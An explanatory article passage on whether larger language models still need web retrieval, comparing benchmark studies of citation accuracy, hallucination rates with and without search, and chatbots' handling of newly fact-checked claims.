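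Digi.no reports that Elisabet Carrera, who heads Wikimedia Norway, was more worried and said that AI search undermines Wikipedia's model. A University of Washington paper, described in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), estimated that Google's AI summaries had reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Google disputes the measure.

Some readers go on to edit or donate, so if visits to Wikipedia keep falling, there could be fewer people to update articles and correct contradictions. Chatbots that answer from Wikipedia could then make their own source worse by keeping readers away from it. The fall in visits alone does not show that this has happened, since the number of active editors may not have fallen too.

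## Do larger models still need retrieval?

A chatbot with enough facts stored in memory would not need to consult Wikipedia, and the largest models store a great many. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% without web access on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. If models keep growing, retrieval might become unnecessary for more and more subjects.

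Two papers from late 2022 suggested that larger models still need retrieval. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on questions about an entity was closely related to the number of training documents that mentioned it. Mallen and colleagues found that models could reliably recall facts only about popular entities and needed retrieval for the rest. Both papers studied models several generations older than today's. Larger models may since have closed the gap in accuracy between popular and rare subjects, or they may still be unreliable on even rarer ones.

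### Recall by size and popularity

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of both factors by asking 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from health and climate change to biometric voter registration. The models answered from memory.

Software called SourceVerify looked up the 8,913 resulting references in bibliographic databases and compared them field by field. Each field $i$ has a weight $w_i$: 0.25 for the title, 0.25 for an identifier such as a DOI, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and the journal or publisher. Its value $v_i$ is 1 for a match, −1 for a contradiction, 0 if the software could not confirm it, and something in between for a partial match. The score for authenticity is:

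$$\text{authenticity}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

The sums leave out any field missing from the reference. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.60. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a score for relevance to the topic to get the quality of the reference.

They then fitted a curve to the results of 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

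$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the training text covered it. The paper does not give the unit of $P$, but it must be billions, because a plain count would give every model a score of nearly 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the 1.2 million works on climate change, the sum in brackets is 1.47 and the predicted quality is 0.81. The same calculation for other sizes and topics gives:

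| Topic | Works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

By this formula, a model must be about twice as large to score the same on a topic with a tenth as many works ($10^{0.46/1.48}\approx2$). Larger models do better on rare topics too, but they still score far lower on them than on common ones.

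DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the formula's 0.91, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, where the formula gives 0.56. It was not among the 16 models used to fit the formula, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

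The explanation they propose is interference, as in the associative memory where overlapping facts add noise to each other. If the vectors point in nearly random directions in $N$ dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$. The model can recall a fact if its signal $s$, which grows with how often the fact occurs in training, is stronger than this noise:

$$s>\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

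Most facts are rare. Smith and colleagues estimate that the concept in position $k$ on a list ordered by frequency occurs about $k^{-1.23}$ times as often as the first. If the signal is proportional to frequency, a model with $N$ dimensions can recall facts down to about position $N^{0.41}$. A model with ten times as many dimensions would then recall only about two and a half times as many facts, and the added facts would all be rarer than the old ones. The theory does not determine the exact curve, and Smith and colleagues chose an S-shaped one because the score has to stay between 0 and 1.

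The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous papers. The smallest models often had little to recall. For example, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years.

Size and popularity together account for 60% of the variation in the scores. Training also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, averaged 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the older Llama 3.1 70B (0.45 against 0.61). The study is correlational and covers only English-language references, so the coefficients may not apply to birthplaces or film casts. A topic with only 32 works also offers few correct answers to a request for ten, which may lower its scores for reasons unrelated to memory.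 However, the models could choose which papers to list, which made the test easier than a question about one obscure footballer.

Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so his co-authors checked its accuracy. Of 301 ratings by the software, 94.4% matched those of human reviewers. Every mismatch involved a real paper that the software had failed to confirm, so the scores probably understate the models' recall slightly.

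### More knowledge and more overshadowing

These results are compatible with the law of knowledge overshadowing, by which larger models more often replace a rare fact with a popular one, because the two studies measured different things. The law describes a relative rate, which does not show how often a model is right. A small model that has barely learned the popular fact cannot often use it in the wrong place.

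Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model gives the popular answer 40% of the time where that answer is right and 8% of the time in the rare setting, where it is wrong. Its relative rate is 8/40, or 20%. A larger model gives the popular answer 90% and 27% of the time, so its relative rate is 30%. But in the rare setting, the larger model could also give the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the small model. The larger model would then have better overall recall despite more overshadowing.

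The proposed mechanisms are harder to reconcile. Smith and colleagues assume that vectors point in nearly random directions and so overlap less as a model grows. But training gives similar names similar vectors, and extra dimensions need not separate those. A larger model may therefore reduce interference between unrelated facts more than it reduces confusion between two footballers.

The references are weak evidence of this. Of the references from Llama 3.1 8B that SourceVerify did not fully verify, about 40% fell into the middle categories, which include real papers with some wrong details. The rest matched nothing. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the middle share was about 54%. The larger model made fewer errors, but a larger share of them may have been near misses. The middle categories also include references that the software could not settle, so this comparison can't replace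 a test that uses the same pairs of similar people on models of different sizes.

### The same models with and without search

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, allows a direct comparison between a more capable model and a model with a search tool. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, a language model playing the user writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

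Another system splits the replies into claims and checks each one. It can search the web up to five times per claim and reads the full text of likely sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist as described or does not fully support the claim. In one example, a reply cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that this question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says that the answers should not change over time.

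For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, based on up to 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, it is the share of 600 replies with at least one invented package, import or function call. The average therefore combines two kinds of percentage:

| Model | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
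| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Haiku was the least capable Claude model in the test and Opus the most capable. On research questions, moving from Haiku to Opus lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, and giving Opus a search tool lowered it by another 54. On programming questions, Opus did much better than Haiku, but search did not help Opus further. Search also did not help GPT-5.2 on law questions. In both cases the rate rose slightly with search, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

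The rates measure unsupported claims, which include true claims with a faulty citation and claims that the source only partly supports. They therefore do not mean that most of what Opus wrote without search was false. A model without search also has to recall both the fact and its source, which few users ask for. The automatic checker was imperfect too. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim.

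Search was much better at producing real sources than at making models report them correctly. On research questions, the two kinds of failure were:

| Model | Faulty citation | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

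Fan and colleagues observe that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a search result, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers it had not read in full. Encyclopedia articles are ordinary web pages and summarise a subject in plain terms. The difference in sources may explain why search helped Claude more, but the researchers did not test this by giving both models the same sources.

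Hallucination rates rose over the three turns for questions about law, research and medicine. Each model read the whole conversation before replying, including its own earlier mistakes. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Later questions may also have been harder, because the simulated user was told to ask something specific. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn as broad requests narrowed to a particular function or error.

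Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions without follow-ups, some about invented paintings and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as the dimensions of a work by the artist Abir Karmakar. The models tended to decline the questions about invented works and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it has not learned the fact. A chatbot that searched only when a subject seemed completely unknown would therefore fail to search on many of the questions where retrieval would help most.

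### Knowing more or declining more

Models released since then are considerably better at answering from memory. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult questions on subjects such as business, health, law and the humanities. The company presents it as a test of recall and mentions no search tool, so the models presumably answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a model loses no points for declining to answer.

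When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. On a later leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 43. The company then removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

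The company also publishes a hallucination rate, but it leaves the right answers out of the denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals would have a hallucination rate of 80%, although only 8% of its responses were wrong. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of refusing when it lacks the right answer, so it is not comparable with a rate per claim or per reply.

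The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of what two of the leading models did. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let $a$ be the share of right answers. With a hallucination rate of 11%, the share of wrong answers is $0.11(1-a)$, and the net score gives $a-0.11(1-a)=0.54$, so $a$ is about 0.59. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 68%, and subtracting the net score of 46 leaves 22% wrong. Rounded, the results are:

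| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon did not know, it usually declined or gave a partial answer. This would help users most in a chatbot that searched instead of declining, because each refusal marks a question that the model should look up. Fable 5.1 would more often give a wrong answer instead of searching.

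Fable's result draws on more than one model's memory. Its leaderboard label includes "default fallback", which means another Claude model can answer when Fable's safeguards intervene. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a different Artificial Analysis index, an earlier version, Fable 5, handed roughly 8% of tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

A small model can have a low hallucination rate. The lowest on the earlier leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. It must have declined, or only partly answered, nearly every question it could not get right. Model size seems to matter more for how much a model knows. When Artificial Analysis first ran the test, it found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and suggested that the model's 3 trillion parameters might be the reason. But even Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the revised test, missed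 about a third of the questions. It would miss a smaller share of everyday questions, since Artificial Analysis keeps removing easy ones from the test.

### Facts that change after training

However large a model is, its memory cannot include events that happened after its training text ended. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, an error similar to attributing one entity's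 facts to another.

In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact tested what happens when reliable information first appears online. Reporters asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in five months. The charity did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. The trial also concentrated on claims that were already misleading people, many of them about fake or mislabelled pictures.

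ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. After Full Fact published its fact check, all three corrected their answers. In several other cases, chatbots cited Full Fact's articles in their corrected answers, so at least some of them could search the web. Before the fact checks were published, a search may have found little except the false claim. One Gemini model linked to fake news articles to support a false statement about King Charles.

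Publishing a fact check did not always correct the chatbots' answers. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission after the fact check was online. Grok had invented a remark by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

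OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company repeated the test. Google ran this retest after the fact checks were available, so it does not show how the website would have answered earlier.

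Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of chatbot responses to news questions contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The share was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The benchmark is the company's own, and automatic judges calibrated against its experts scored the responses. The published summary does not separate the effect of search.

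Search also leaves open where the evidence should come from. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of commercial chatbots, some with web search, and concludes that the most promising approach to automated fact-checking is to connect a language model to a curated database of evidence. Such a database would have to cover many topics, deal with conflicting evidence and stay up to date. Wikipedia's volunteers already do much the same work.
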